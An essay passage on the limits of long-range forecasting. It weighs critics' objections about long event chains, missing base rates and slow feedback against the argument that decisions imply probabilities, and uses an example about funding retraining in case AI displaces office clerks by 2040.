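Some forecasters think it is a mistake to forecast more than a few years ahead. In 2023 two speakers from GeoVane, which publishes a newsletter on forecasting, argued in *the promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* that the long-range answers in the 2022 tournament were closer to an opinion poll than to forecasts. They gave several reasons. A distant event depends on many earlier ones, and a change in any of them changes its probability. Some events, such as human extinction, have never happened and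 so have no base rate. And since results take decades to arrive, researchers can't improve their methods at a practical speed. The speakers worried that weak long-range forecasts would waste talented people's time and make officials less willing to trust the short-range ones that work.

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied how a change in one part of the international system causes delayed and unintended changes elsewhere. He wrote in 2012 that when people can't see what lies ahead, "perhaps it is better not to try." Tetlock and two colleagues replied that parts of such systems can still be predictable, and that researchers should look for them by asking questions whose answers are neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible to predict. The later results on nuclear weapons support this reply, but only for a subject that changes slowly.

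The argument about long chains of events applies to detailed scenarios like Kokotajlo's, but much less to a single outcome that could come about in many ways. The complaint about missing feedback is much harder to answer, because no one has shown that people can give accurate probabilities for AI's effect on the economy by 2050, and no one will be able to show it soon.

The usual argument for putting probabilities on long-range forecasts is that people who make long-range decisions rely on them whether they state them or not. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on a retraining system that would save $10 billion if AI displaced most office clerks by 2040, and nothing otherwise. Ignoring interest, the system is worth building if the chance of that displacement is above 10%. An official who refuses to give a probability and doesn't build the system has acted as though the chance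 were below 10%. It would be better to state that judgment so that colleagues could ask the reasons for it.

This reply shows that the judgement is unavoidable, not that it is accurate. The critics could accept the reply and still object to presenting "23% by 2040" as though it were a weather forecast. In this case the official only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 10%. If well-informed people's answers run from 3% to 40%, another expert survey probably won't settle that. The government could instead spend $50 million on a pilot, write down which results by 2029 would justify spending the other $950 million, and choose now who will judge them.
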